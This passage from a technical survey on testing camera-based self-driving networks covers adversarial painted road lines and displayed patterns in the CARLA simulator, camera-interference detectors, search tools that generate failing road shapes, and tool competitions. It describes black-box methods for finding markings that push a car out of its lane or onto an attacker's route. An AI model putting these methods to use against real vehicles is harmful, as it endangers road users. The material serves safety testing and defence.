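| Right bend | Steering sum | 24.5 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
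| Right bend | Path deviation | 40.2 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Right bend | Steering difference | 100 | 99.2 | 95.2 |

On straight roads, the network left its lane in three quarters of the drives when the score was the steering difference, but a tester using the steering sum would have concluded that it was almost immune to painted lines. The steering sum fails because the car corrects itself. If the car steers 0.3 to the left for ten frames and then 0.3 to the right for ten frames, the steering difference is 6 but the sum is zero, even though the car may have crossed into the opposite lane in between.

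The 95.2% mainly shows that the search had found a reliable way to cause a collision on that right bend. These percentages come from a search, so they are not crash rates.

### Why right turns were the most vulnerable

On the right bend, Boloor and colleagues tested 375 patterns of two parallel lines. The most effective patterns were rotated by 90 to 115 degrees, and narrow gaps between the lines worked slightly better than wide ones. To find out why, they traced the 200 strongest activations in the network's fifth convolutional layer back to the pixels that caused them.

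On the unpainted right bend, the network steered +0.58 (positive values mean right), and the traced pixels followed the double yellow line down the middle of the road. With the painted lines, it steered −0.18, and the traced pixels lay mostly on the new lines. On an ordinary left bend, it steered −0.24, and the traced pixels lay on the kerb. Boloor and colleagues conclude that the network mistook the painted lines for a kerb and steered left to avoid them.

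This evidence is thin because it compares only one frame of each kind and shows a resemblance, not a cause. A more direct test would be to remove the kerb from the left bend and check whether the network still steered left. The driving results offer some support. The simulated traffic keeps to the right, so the opposite lane is on the left, and the cars went into it on all three kinds of road even though the steering difference rewards errors in both directions.

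The shape of the road may also matter, although the experiments did not separate this from the kerb effect. A car that keeps to the right follows the tighter inside of a right bend, and in the two example frames the right bend required more than twice as much steering as the left. A pattern that only cancelled the steering would therefore do more harm on the right bend. A straight road needs hardly any steering, so such a pattern would have little to cancel. The network had also learned to recover from small deviations, because its training had started the car from randomly shifted positions.

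Yang, Boloor and colleagues repeated the test on 40 stretches of road in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (2020), so the pattern does not depend on a single bend. They used CARLA's penalties of 2 points for leaving the lane, 6 for hitting a vehicle or fixed object and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. The table shows the average penalty after Bayesian optimisation placed one black rectangle on the road.

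| Road | No other traffic | Cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| Left bend | 1.83 | 4.70 |
| Right bend | 3.00 | 5.14 |

Right bends were again the worst. Left bends looked the safest on empty roads, but their penalty more than doubled with traffic, probably because cars that strayed into the opposite lane could then hit other vehicles. The lack of collisions on the left bend in the earlier study is therefore weak evidence that left bends are safe.

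### Leading the car down another road

Boloor and colleagues also tried to make the imitation network take a wrong turn at a three-way junction. They first recorded how it steered when told to take the road the attacker wanted. They then restored the original route command and searched for lines that made the steering match the recording. An attempt succeeded only if the car took the attacker's road without any infraction.

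| Correct route | Attacker's route | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Straight | 25.9 |
| Left | Straight | 23.7 |
| Straight | Right | 14.8 |
| Left | Right | 14.3 |
| Right | Left | 1.4 |
| Straight | Left | 0 |

At junctions, the painted lines almost never made the car turn left, although on bends they had mostly pushed it that way. To turn left, the car has to cross the opposite lane and end up in the correct one, so a rough push to the left is not enough. The network also uses a separate set of final layers for each route command, so results for lane-following may not hold at junctions.

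Attacks that adapt during the drive do better. *Beyond Crash* reports a CARLA experiment in which a vehicle ahead displayed changing patterns to the tested car. The tested car ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, and the result was the same for both driving agents, SimLingo and TCP.

### Search compared with GAN attacks

Bayesian optimisation needs only the network's steering angles, or the car's positions if the search measures path deviation, whereas a GAN attack normally needs the network's gradients. An outside tester could therefore use Bayesian optimisation on a commercial system without access to its internals, provided that the system runs in a simulator.

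The search requires many drives. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 drives of Bayesian optimisation with their own method, which uses the network's gradients. The gradient method pastes rectangles onto recorded frames, calculates how each rectangle's shape and colour affect the steering, and adjusts them accordingly. To allow for the car's self-correction, it uses three recordings of each road: a normal drive, one that drifts left and one that drifts right.

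| | Bayesian optimisation | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the network's weights | No | Yes |
| Simulator runs per stretch of road | 1,000 | 61 |
| Time per stretch of road | 7 to 25 hours | Up to 2.5 hours |
| Penalty, one black rectangle (4 parameters) | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| Penalty, five coloured rectangles (35 parameters) | 4.73 | 6.65 |

With four parameters, Bayesian optimisation and the gradient method were nearly equal. With 35, far above Frazier's limit of about 20, Bayesian optimisation gained little from the extra parameters, while the gradient method caused considerably more damage. A manufacturer that has the network's weights has little reason to search without them, at least for patterns like these.

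A trained AdvGAN generator is much faster per test, taking about 0.005 seconds per frame. But each of its images tests one steering output, while each trial of the line search tests a whole drive, including the car's attempts to recover. An image has far too many pixels for Bayesian optimisation, and black-box methods that can handle images need many more trials. Fernandez and colleagues optimised their roadside patches by adding random noise to the current patch, subtracting the same noise, and moving towards whichever version worked better. Their 6,000 queries per patch came from 150 rounds with 20 noise patterns each. They also averaged each result over five slightly altered copies of the image, so the true number may have been 30,000. This many queries was practical because each needed one model output and no new drive.

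Painted lines are more realistic than the GAN-based attacks. AdvGAN's perturbations exist only in the camera data, and PhysGAN's signs depend on fine detail that printing can blur. Real roads already have black lines from tyres and repairs, so a failure on them matters even without an attacker. The test oracle is also sound, because a thin black line doesn't change where the car should go, while the correct steering is less certain in altered weather.

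However, nobody in these studies painted a real road. Yang and colleagues optimised their patterns for a clear noon, and the patterns had less effect in other conditions. For five rectangles found by Bayesian optimisation, the penalty fell from 4.73 to 3.81 in rain and to 2.67 at sunset. Accidental marks would rarely match the best pattern exactly, and the studies do not estimate how often a road contains marks that are close enough to have an effect.

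### When other parts of the car overrule the network

The network in these tests sent its steering directly to the simulated wheels. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether patches would also work on three newer CARLA agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without altering the agents' code. They generated the patches with access to the network's weights and put them on a straight road and a right turn.

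Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents, but patches designed to steer it off course failed on TCP and NEAT, even though they changed the networks' outputs. Both agents have a rule that steers towards the next GPS point on the route if the planned path differs too much from it. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT stayed on course even with the rule off, probably because of the controller that converts its waypoints into steering. The researchers calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the test town.

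Most of the lane departures that Boloor and colleagues found might therefore not occur in a newer agent, even if its network misread the lines the same way. But the rule is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Crash*, in which TCP followed the attacker's route most of the time. A screen that stays in front of the car can continuously correct its influence, while a patch on the road can influence the car only once. The two studies also used different versions of CARLA and may have run TCP with different rules. Running both attacks on the same copy of TCP would settle the question.

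### Camera interference and a detector

In the AD² study (see the section on AdvGAN), Sahu and colleagues also varied how often the camera interference (blur, coloured strips or ghost objects) occurred. The table gives the driving scores of TransFuser and InterFuser under blur, at 20 frames per second.

| Blurred frames | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
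| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Blurring every 11th frame, or about two per second, lowered TransFuser's score by 64 points. Only two collisions with vehicles caused that loss, and a third would have lowered the score to 21.6. The ghost-object results also show how erratic scores from a single route can be. TransFuser scored 23.4 with weak ghost objects on every frame, but 1.1 with the same ghost objects on only every fourth frame.

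The driving score also doesn't show what went wrong. Under constant blur, TransFuser covered 65% of the route, had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and scored 0.13. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, it scored 0.26 because it got stuck after 0.3% of the route, though it had no infractions. The collisions are far more dangerous than getting stuck. Without an attack, InterFuser scored 74.2 because it drove slowly and ran out of time, though it also had no infractions. With blur on every 11th frame, it finished the route but ran a red light.

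Sahu and colleagues' detector compares the three camera images with each other and with the previous frame, and labels each input as normal or as one of the three attacks. Each check takes 0.16 milliseconds. The detector has 1.1 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as CyberDet, an earlier detector that reached 98.1% accuracy on the same data.

The new detector was 100% accurate on a route it had not trained on, with no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples. With that sample size, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 600, or one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 checks per second. The detector would need a much longer test before it was used to stop a car at each alarm.

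Attacks that a detector was not trained on are likely to be harder to catch. Sahu and colleagues also tried two methods that train only on normal images. Both recognised every blurred image, but neither could reliably tell the other two attacks from normal driving, and their overall accuracy was about 40%. The new detector, trained on all three attacks, would probably also miss painted road lines, because a real line looks the same to every camera and moves smoothly from one frame to the next.

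## Searching for road shapes that make a lane-keeping network fail

Boloor and colleagues painted lines on existing roads. Other searches change only the road's shape and check whether the network keeps the car in its lane from start to finish. Most of them test a version of DAVE-2 in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. The road always has two lanes, a yellow centre line and white edge lines, and it runs over flat grass on a clear day.

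An early tool of this kind is AsFault, which Gambi, Müller and Fraser published in 2019. Its genetic algorithm searches only for roads that make the car leave its lane. Later tools are also designed to find where failure begins and how many different kinds of road cause it.

### Turning a road into numbers

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, describe a road by its control points, a list of positions that the centre line passes through. Their starting roads have ten control points, each 25 metres from the one before. A smooth curve called a Catmull-Rom spline joins them. The curve between two control points, P₁ and P₂, also depends on the points before and after them, P₀ and P₃. Halfway along, it passes through

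(−P₀ + 9P₁ + 9P₂ − P₃) / 16

Suppose the control points are (0, 0), (0, 25), (0, 50) and (25, 50), so that the road runs north and then turns right. Halfway between the second and third points, the road is at (−1.6, 39.1), so it swings 1.6 metres to the left before the right-hand bend. Each control point affects up to four stretches of road, so moving one can reshape about 100 metres.

The search alters a road by moving a control point a few metres. It then checks that the new road is valid, which means it starts and ends in different places, fits inside a square of fixed size and does not cross itself. Some tools also reject very sharp turns. If the road is invalid, the search tries another change instead of simulating it.

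Other generators describe a road by its curvature, or how sharply it bends, along its length. Frenetic (2021) applies a genetic algorithm to a list of curvatures, and FreneticV (2022) extends it to produce fewer roads that cross themselves. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) combines this kind of encoding with a search for varied roads. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes a version in which a road is a list of five, seven or nine curvatures, one for every 15 metres, each between −0.07 and 0.07. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so the sharpest possible bend has a radius of about 14 metres. A random list of curvatures is much more likely to give a valid road than a random set of points.

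The usual fitness function is the smallest value, over the whole drive, of

w/2 − d

where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance from the car's centre to the middle of the lane. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays 1.5 metres at its worst moment scores 0.5. If it strays 2.3 metres, it scores −0.3 and has failed. The search tries to lower this number. Only the worst moment counts, so a car that weaves along the whole road can score the same as one that drifts once.

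### DeepJanus and the edge of failure

A search that only lowers this number can end up with hairpins that nobody could drive. Riccio and Tonella's tool, DeepJanus, looks for the boundary between success and failure, which they call the frontier of behaviours. It searches for pairs of very similar roads, where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. The search works as follows:

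1. Take 12 random roads that the network drives correctly. Copy each one and move a control point in the copy, which gives 12 pairs.
2. Simulate both roads in each pair and multiply their fitness values.
3. Select pairs with a low product that also differ from the pairs found so far.
4. Change one road in each selected pair, replace up to two of the worst pairs with fresh ones, and return to step 2. Riccio and Tonella ran 100 generations.

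The product guides the search towards the boundary from both sides. Two roads that score 0.5 and 0.4 have a product of 0.2, while a pair closer to the boundary, with scores of 0.1 and 0.1, has a product of 0.01. If the car fails on both roads, with scores of −0.3 and −0.4, the product is 0.12, and the search can lower it by making the roads easier. When the car passes on one road and fails on the other, the product is negative, and DeepJanus sets it to −1, the best possible value.

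Selection also uses a second formula:

distance to the nearest stored pair − k × distance between the two roads in the pair

With k set to 0.01, this mostly rewards variety. A separate rule does more to keep the two roads alike. When DeepJanus finds a pair that resembles a stored one, it keeps only the pair whose roads are closer to each other.

### A well-trained and a poorly trained network

Riccio and Tonella trained DAVE-2 twice, with the same settings but different roads, and ran DeepJanus ten times on each version. To judge the failed roads, they used American highway guidelines, which recommend a bend radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at 15 mph, the car's top speed in these tests.

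| | Well-trained | Poorly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Training roads | 30 varied roads | One road shaped like a sine wave |
| Failed roads at the boundary | 142 | 229 |
| Failed roads that met the guideline | 1 (0.7%) | 56 (24%) |
| Average distance of failed roads from a straight road | 57.2 | 55.6 |

All but one of the well-trained network's failures were on roads with bends tighter than the design guideline allows. The exception had a bend with a radius just 11 centimetres above the minimum. The poorly trained network failed on many roads that met the guideline, although it had been trained on sharper bends. Its training road followed the curve y = 10 sin(x/10), which gives bends with a radius of 10 metres, well below the guideline. The road lacked variety because it repeated the same bend, alternating left and right at regular intervals.

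The last row of the table shows how much a straight road must change before the car fails. The two networks differ much less clearly on this measure. The difference is only 3% and is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). For the roads in each pair that the car completed, the difference was larger (56.0 against 52.9) and significant.

People could also tell the networks apart by looking at the roads. In each comparison, Riccio and Tonella showed two people one road from each network's failures and asked which would be easier to drive. Both people chose the poorly trained network's road in 79 of 100 comparisons and the other road in 9, and they disagreed in the remaining 12. The 100 comparisons apparently include 10 attention checks with obvious answers, but removing these checks would barely change the result.

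DeepJanus applied the highway guideline only after the search, so most of its failures were on roads that the guideline rules out. A tester checking whether the well-trained network is safe on acceptable roads would learn more from a search that rejects roads that violate the guideline. The single failure on an acceptable road does not show that others are rare.

### DeepHyperion: keeping the most critical road of each kind

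DeepJanus gives an engineer a list of roads but does not describe what they have in common. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) places roads on a map whose axes are properties such as the number of turns. Each cell holds the most critical road found so far with that combination of properties, even if roads in other cells are far more critical.

The method, MAP-Elites, starts with a few varied roads. It then picks a filled cell at random, changes the road in it, simulates the new road and finds the cell where it belongs. The new road goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if its current road has a higher fitness value.

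Suppose the axes are the number of turns and the radius of the sharpest bend, grouped into 5-metre bands, and fitness is the distance to the lane edge in metres.

| Road | Origin | Turns | Sharpest bend (m) | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 2 | 17 | 0.9 | Stored |
| B | Random | 5 | 8 | 0.2 | Stored |
| C | Changed from A | 3 | 12 | 0.6 | Stored in an empty cell |
| D | Changed from C | 3 | 11 | −0.1 | Replaces C |
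| E | Changed from D | 3 | 13 | 0.3 | Discarded |
| F | Changed from B | 4 | 9 | −0.2 | Stored in an empty cell |

The map then looks like this:

| Sharpest bend | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 m | A: 0.9 | | | |
| 10–15 m | | D: fails | | |
| 5–10 m | | | F: fails | B: 0.2 |

Four of the 12 cells (33%) are filled, and two (17%) contain a failure. A genetic algorithm that kept only the two best roads would have kept D and F and dropped A, which was far from failing. The map keeps A because it is the most critical road found so far with two gentle turns, and changing it may produce a road that fills an empty cell.

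The percentages depend on the size of the map, which grows when DeepHyperion finds a more extreme road. If the next road had seven turns and a sharpest bend of 22 metres, the map would grow to 24 cells, and the filled share would fall from 33% to 21% even though the search had explored more. To compare tools, Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore redraw all their maps on a common grid. A cell may also be empty either because the search missed that kind of road or because no valid road of that kind exists.

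### Choosing the axes

To choose the axes, the four researchers first labelled 40 random roads, with two people judging each road. They agreed on three properties: how gentle the turns were, how complex the shape was and how many compass directions the road covered. They then labelled another 400 roads and looked for formulas that matched their ratings.

| Property | Formula | Correlation with the ratings |
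|---|---|---|
| Gentle turns | Radius of the sharpest bend | 0.58 |
| Complexity | Number of changes of direction above 5° | 0.63 |
| Directions | Number of 10° sectors that the road points into | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about 36% of the variation, so the formulas are rough substitutes for human judgement. Zohdinasab and colleagues added two measures of the drive itself: how much the steering angle varied and the car's average distance from the lane centre.

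Their maps showed the clearest failure regions when at least one axis measured how the car drove. The researchers suggest that such axes may be more useful than road shape for explaining failures. But a car that leaves its lane also tends to have a poor average position, so an axis based on average position partly repeats the test result. An engineer can learn from it that drifting cars are likely to leave the lane, but not which roads make them drift. The map of turns against sharpest bend could have shown this, but no region of it had a high probability of failure.

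A cell counted as such a region only if its failure rate was above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 65%. Assuming the usual 95% interval, a cell in which every road failed would need at least eight roads to qualify. The search may not have put enough roads into each cell to reveal a pattern.

### How much of the map the searches filled

Zohdinasab and colleagues used DeepHyperion and DeepJanus to test a DAVE-2 network trained on 30 random roads. Each run lasted ten hours, and they repeated each experiment ten times. The grids had up to 625 cells (25 by 25). With steering variation and average position as axes, DeepHyperion filled 111.8 cells on average (about 18%) and found failures in 53.4 of them, while DeepJanus found failures in only about 5 cells. On the other four pairs of axes, DeepHyperion found failures in at least 10.5 cells and filled at least 47.7 more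 cells than DeepJanus.

Much of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. DeepJanus simulates many roads but reports only a small, varied set of pairs at the boundary. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) repeated the comparison and also counted the roads DeepJanus had tried and discarded. With those included, DeepJanus found about as many failing cells as DeepHyperion's successor on two of three pairs of axes.

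The successor, DeepHyperion-CS, uses a contribution score to help choose which road to change next. A road's score is the number of its altered versions that were added to the map divided by the number of times the search selected it, and an untried road scores 1. The tool ranks roads by score for half of its choices and picks at random for the rest. It found more failing cells than the original on two of the three pairs of axes and about as many on the third.

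AsFault found almost no failures in the same comparison. This is weak evidence about AsFault in its intended use, because Zohdinasab had to cut its long roads into segments to place them on the map. She suggests that AsFault may work better at higher speeds and on longer roads.

Zohdinasab also compared the failing cells with the roads in the network's training data.

| Axes | Failing cells without a training road | Failing cells with a training road |
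|---|---|---|
| Average position and steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Average position and number of turns | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Steering variation and sharpest bend | 12.1 | 0 |

In the second row, nearly half of the new failing cells already contained a training road on which the car had driven correctly. One correct drive in a cell is therefore poor evidence that the network can handle that kind of road, and adding training roads only to empty cells would miss many of these failures.

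### The road-generation competition

Since 2021, an annual workshop on search-based testing (called SBST until 2022 and now SBFT) has held a competition for tools that test self-driving cars. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the third edition, in which six tools each had three hours per run to make two driving systems leave their lane.

Of the two systems, only DAVE-2 is a neural network. It was trained to steer using drives by the other, BeamNG.AI, which is the simulator's own driver. BeamNG.AI plans its path from the shape of the whole road, which it has in advance, so its failures are not evidence about end-to-end driving networks.

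The two systems also had different speed limits and failure thresholds. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and failed when 85% of the car was outside the lane, while DAVE-2 drove at up to 25 km/h and failed when 10% was outside. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion counted a failure when the car's centre crossed the lane edge, or when roughly half the car was outside. Failure counts from these experiments therefore cannot be compared directly.

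The competition scored tools on the variety of failures they found. Biagiola and colleagues built a map with four axes: directions covered, sharpest curvature, steering variation and average position. Each axis had ten bands, giving 10,000 cells. They placed each failure on the map using only the 30 metres of road before and after the point where the car left its lane. A tool's score for a run was the number of cells in which it found failures during that run, divided by the number in which any tool found failures in any run.

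The table gives averages per run, and the final score is the sum for the two systems.

| Tool | Roads made for DAVE-2 | Valid | DAVE-2 failures | BeamNG.AI failures | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 134.2 | 96.1% | 6.0 | 43.3 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 184.2 | 96.8% | 4.2 | 30.3 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 529.8 | 52.5% | 0.4 | 22.8 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 160.8 | 100% | 1.4 | 13.5 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 103.6 | 98.5% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.040 |
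| Spirale | 232.0 | 80.4% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.006 |

CRAG won on both systems. It divides road lengths and curvatures into categories and systematically tries combinations of them. RIGAA came second. It combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

The columns for DAVE-2 and BeamNG.AI appear to be swapped in Biagiola and colleagues' score table. It lists a score of 0.064 for WOGAN on DAVE-2, where WOGAN averaged 0.4 failures, and only 0.006 on BeamNG.AI, where it averaged 22.8. They are therefore probably mistaken in attributing WOGAN's third place to good performance on DAVE-2. Switching the columns doesn't change the final ranking, but WOGAN's third place is then due to its results on BeamNG.AI, which is not a neural network.

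Once the columns are corrected, the scores also show a weakness of the map. Dividing each tool's average number of DAVE-2 failures by its DAVE-2 score gives between 67 and 71 for all six tools, which means that together they reached about 70 cells. They found 73 failures over all runs, so nearly every failure had its own cell. The map had so many cells for so few failures that the variety score was little more than a count of failures.

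### WOGAN: a GAN that proposes roads

WOGAN uses a GAN as a search tool. Its generator produces a short list of curvatures, from which the simulator builds a road and draws the camera images as usual. Unlike DeepRoad or AdvGAN, it does not alter any images. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition*, call it an online method because the GAN trains while the test campaign is running. The campaign works as follows:

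1. Simulate some random valid roads and record how close the car came to leaving its lane on each.
2. Train a separate network to predict this result from the curvatures alone.
3. Train the GAN, with the most critical roads found so far as its "real" samples.
4. Let the generator propose new roads, and use the predictor to choose the one that seems most critical.
5. Simulate that road, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

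The method is black-box and uses a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives each sample a score of any size instead of a probability between 0 and 1. If the critical roads score 2.0 on average and the generated ones 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the generator trains to close it. A limit on how quickly the score may change between similar roads keeps the discriminator from widening the gap arbitrarily. The generator can learn from this gap even when its roads are still very different from the critical ones, whereas an ordinary discriminator may then separate the two so sharply that its output hardly changes as the generated roads do.

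WOGAN did not work well on DAVE-2. Over five runs, it simulated about 1,400 valid roads and found only two failures, while CRAG found 30 on about 650. Nearly half of WOGAN's proposed roads were invalid, even though it described roads by their curvature. This may be because critical roads tend to be close to the limit on how sharp a turn can be, so a generator that imitates them will often exceed it.

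WOGAN's short roads may also have mattered. In the 2022 and 2023 competitions, it used five curvatures per road, each covering 15 metres, for a total of roughly 75 metres. A car at 25 km/h covers that distance in about 11 seconds, which leaves little time for small steering errors to build up. The competition compared complete tools, so its results cannot show whether the GAN itself was at fault. Testing a version that keeps the same encoding but replaces the GAN with a genetic algorithm would help settle this.

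### More failures but less variety in 2024

The 2024 competition used the same two driving systems and the same limits. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports results for three tools. CRAG won again, followed by AmbieGenVAE and then OptAngle. AmbieGenVAE runs an evolutionary search through the latent space of a network trained on valid roads, and OptAngle searches over the angles between road segments.

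As a second measure of variety, the organisers sorted the failures into clusters of similar roads and drives, then measured how many clusters each tool had reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them. The map counted for half of the score, and each of the two cluster measures for a quarter.

| Tool | BeamNG.AI failures | BeamNG.AI map coverage | DAVE-2 failures | DAVE-2 map coverage | DAVE-2 clusters reached |
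|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.11 | 16.8 | 0.14 | 96% |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.13 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 35% |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 13% |

OptAngle found four times as many BeamNG.AI failures as CRAG but covered less than half as much of the map, so many of its failures must have been near-copies, which the map is designed to reveal. On DAVE-2, however, AmbieGenVAE and OptAngle had the same map score, although the clusters showed that AmbieGenVAE's failures were much more varied. When a search finds only two or three failures per run, broad clusters are more informative than thousands of small map cells.

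### Choosing among existing roads since 2025

In 2025, the competition moved from generating roads to selecting them from an existing collection. Selection is useful when an engineer has changed a driving system and can repeat only some of its old tests. The competition received one entry, which Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) compared with random selection in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025*. The entry, which Aryan (2025) presented in *RoadGeom Transformer-SDCTest at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition*, predicts failures from the shape of the road. In its developer's own tests, 19% of the selected roads caused a failure, but that figure means little without the share of failing roads in the collection.

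Five tools entered a sister competition at another conference, ICST. It used SensoDat, a collection of 32,580 simulated drives on roads made by Frenetic, FreneticV and a third generator, AmbieGen. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of the roads chosen by the best tool, ITS4SDC, caused failures, compared with 38% for random selection. ITS4SDC needed about 65 seconds of simulated driving per failure, compared with 156 for random selection.

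In 2026, the tools had to put whole sets of tests in order, so that the failures came first. The main measure, APFD, depends on the positions of the failing tests. For m failing tests among n, it is

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the failing tests) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

If two of ten tests fail and the tool puts them in positions 1 and 3, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 0.85. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

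SBFT again had one entry, ITEP4SDC. It scored 0.79, but that score excludes the 86% of test sets for which it failed to return an order (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). ICST had four entries. The best, RoadFury, scored 0.80 and handled every set (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026, *ICST Tool Competition 2026*). It reached the first failure after an average of 52 seconds of simulated driving, compared with 146 seconds for a random order.

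RoadFury's score is better than it looks because the highest possible score is below 1. The failing tests cannot all be in first place, so even a perfect order of n tests with m failures scores 1 − m/(2n). If about 38% of the tests failed, as in the random selection of 2025, that maximum is 0.81. However, the test sets came from a published collection, so tools trained in advance may have learned from some of the same roads.

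These results also provide little evidence about neural networks in particular, because the competition reports describe the driver in the recordings as a "driving AI" without specifying whether it steered from camera images. A tool that only orders existing roads cannot discover kinds of failure that are missing from the collection.

### What a road map leaves out

The maps in these studies contain no other traffic. A car ahead can hide the lane lines, and an oncoming car makes a small drift much more dangerous, but none of the maps' axes would measure either effect. Requirements coverage stays low even when a map is full, because every test is a lane-keeping test.

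Weather is missing too. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests, a snow filter made DAVE-2 fail on roads it had completed with normal images, and a map made in clear weather would have shown those roads as passes. PerturbationDrive's newer search avoids this gap by varying the road and the image together. The organisers of the 2025 and 2026 competitions plan to add obstacles and weather in future editions.

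Adding axes quickly makes the map too large to fill. In 2023, CRAG simulated about 130 valid roads for DAVE-2 in three hours. Even if every road had landed in a new cell, they would have filled only 1.3% of the map's 10,000 cells. Adding axes for five kinds of weather and four levels of traffic would raise the number of cells to 200,000. Testers can use wider bands, but then each cell contains more varied roads, and testers can infer less from one drive about the other roads in its cell.

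Some differences between roads remain hidden no matter how many cells there are. A left bend followed by a right bend can have the same number of turns and the same sharpest radius as two left bends, but it requires the network to reverse its steering. The 440 roads did not vary in lane width, hills or worn markings, so the researchers who labelled them could not have noticed any effect of these features. A failure can also depend on which simulator is used.

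Zohdinasab's thesis proposes DeepTheia, which derives the axes from what a neural network has learned about the inputs, so people don't have to choose them. She tested it only on image classifiers. For roads, it would still find only properties that vary in its data.

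## Searching traffic scenarios against camera-and-LiDAR driving agents

A search that varies other road users, weather and routes has far more parameters than a search over road shapes. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, used scenarios with up to 47 parameters. Most had 26, which gives 67 million combinations even if each parameter has only two possible values. Running them all would take 85 years at 40 seconds per simulated drive.

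A car in traffic must also meet several requirements at once, such as staying in its lane, avoiding pedestrians and stopping at red lights. A tester who spends equal time on each requirement will waste some of it on faults the car never commits. Testing can also easily produce many near-copies of one failure. If the car hits a pedestrian standing in its lane, each change to the position of a second pedestrian two streets away gives a "new" failing scenario.

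Small changes to a scenario can also cause or prevent a collision with no obvious pattern. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a car ahead hid a pedestrian from the tested car. The tested car hit the pedestrian when the car ahead drove at 3 metres per second, but not at 2 or 4. At 2, the tested car was moving slowly enough to stop in time, and at 4, it detected the pedestrian earlier.

### AutoFuzz: ranking scenarios before running them

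Zhong and colleagues' tool, AutoFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by running it on many altered inputs. Its main target was LBC, an end-to-end network that drives in CARLA from camera images alone. AutoFuzz sets up each scenario before the drive starts and works in rounds:

1. A genetic algorithm proposes scenarios and drops any that closely resemble a failure already found.
2. A small neural network, trained on the results of all earlier drives, estimates how likely each scenario is to cause a failure. AutoFuzz keeps the highest-ranked ones.
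3. Where the estimate is still fairly low, AutoFuzz follows the small network's gradient and adjusts the scenario to raise it, within limits that keep the scenario valid.
4. The simulator runs the scenarios, and the results become training data for the next round.

The gradient in step 3 comes from the small network, not from LBC, so the method is black-box. Proposing and ranking takes about 10 seconds per round, less time than a single drive.

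For collisions, the fitness function combines the speed at impact, the smallest distance to other objects, and how close the object was to the centre of the camera's view. When testing LBC, AutoFuzz counts a collision only if it happened in view of the front camera and the car was still moving. This excludes some crashes that LBC could not have avoided.

In four scenarios, AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct failures than the best competing method. One competitor, AV-Fuzzer, a genetic algorithm developed for modular systems such as Apollo, kept finding the same kind of crash. In 700 drives of one scenario, AutoFuzz found 575 distinct failures of LBC, compared with 80 and 70 for two rule-based drivers that knew every object's true position. Because LBC failed so often, these experiments give little evidence of how well AutoFuzz would find rare failures in a better network.

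### Counting distinct failures

AutoFuzz treats two failures as distinct if enough of their parameters differ. A numerical parameter counts as different only if the gap is a large enough share of its range. One of these thresholds is 10% and the other is 50%, but the paper's text and its results table assign them in opposite ways. With 26 parameters, this means that either 13 must differ by 10% of their range or 3 must differ by 50%.

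Both versions of the rule are easy to satisfy. Two values drawn at random from a range differ by at least a tenth of it 81% of the time, so two random scenarios would differ that much in about 21 of 26 parameters. The rule therefore mainly removes the near-copies that a search produces when it alters its own best results. This is useful because, without such a filter, only 42%, 22% and 10% of the failures that three competing methods found in a left-turn scenario were distinct.

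The rule doesn't account for whether two crashes have the same cause. If the car hits a pedestrian in its lane, the same crash with 13 irrelevant parameters changed would count as a second "distinct" failure. A count of 575 may therefore reflect a handful of weaknesses, and an engineer would still have to sort the crashes by cause.

### Retraining on the failures

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether training on the failures could improve LBC. For each of four scenarios, they split 200 failures in half. A rule-based driver acted as the teacher and drove the first hundred, and they briefly trained LBC on camera images from the teacher's successful drives. They then ran the retrained LBC on the other hundred.

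| Scenario | Teacher's successes in the first 100 | Retrained LBC's successes in the other 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn behind a slowing car | 64 | 82 |
| Left turn without traffic lights | 47 | 76 |
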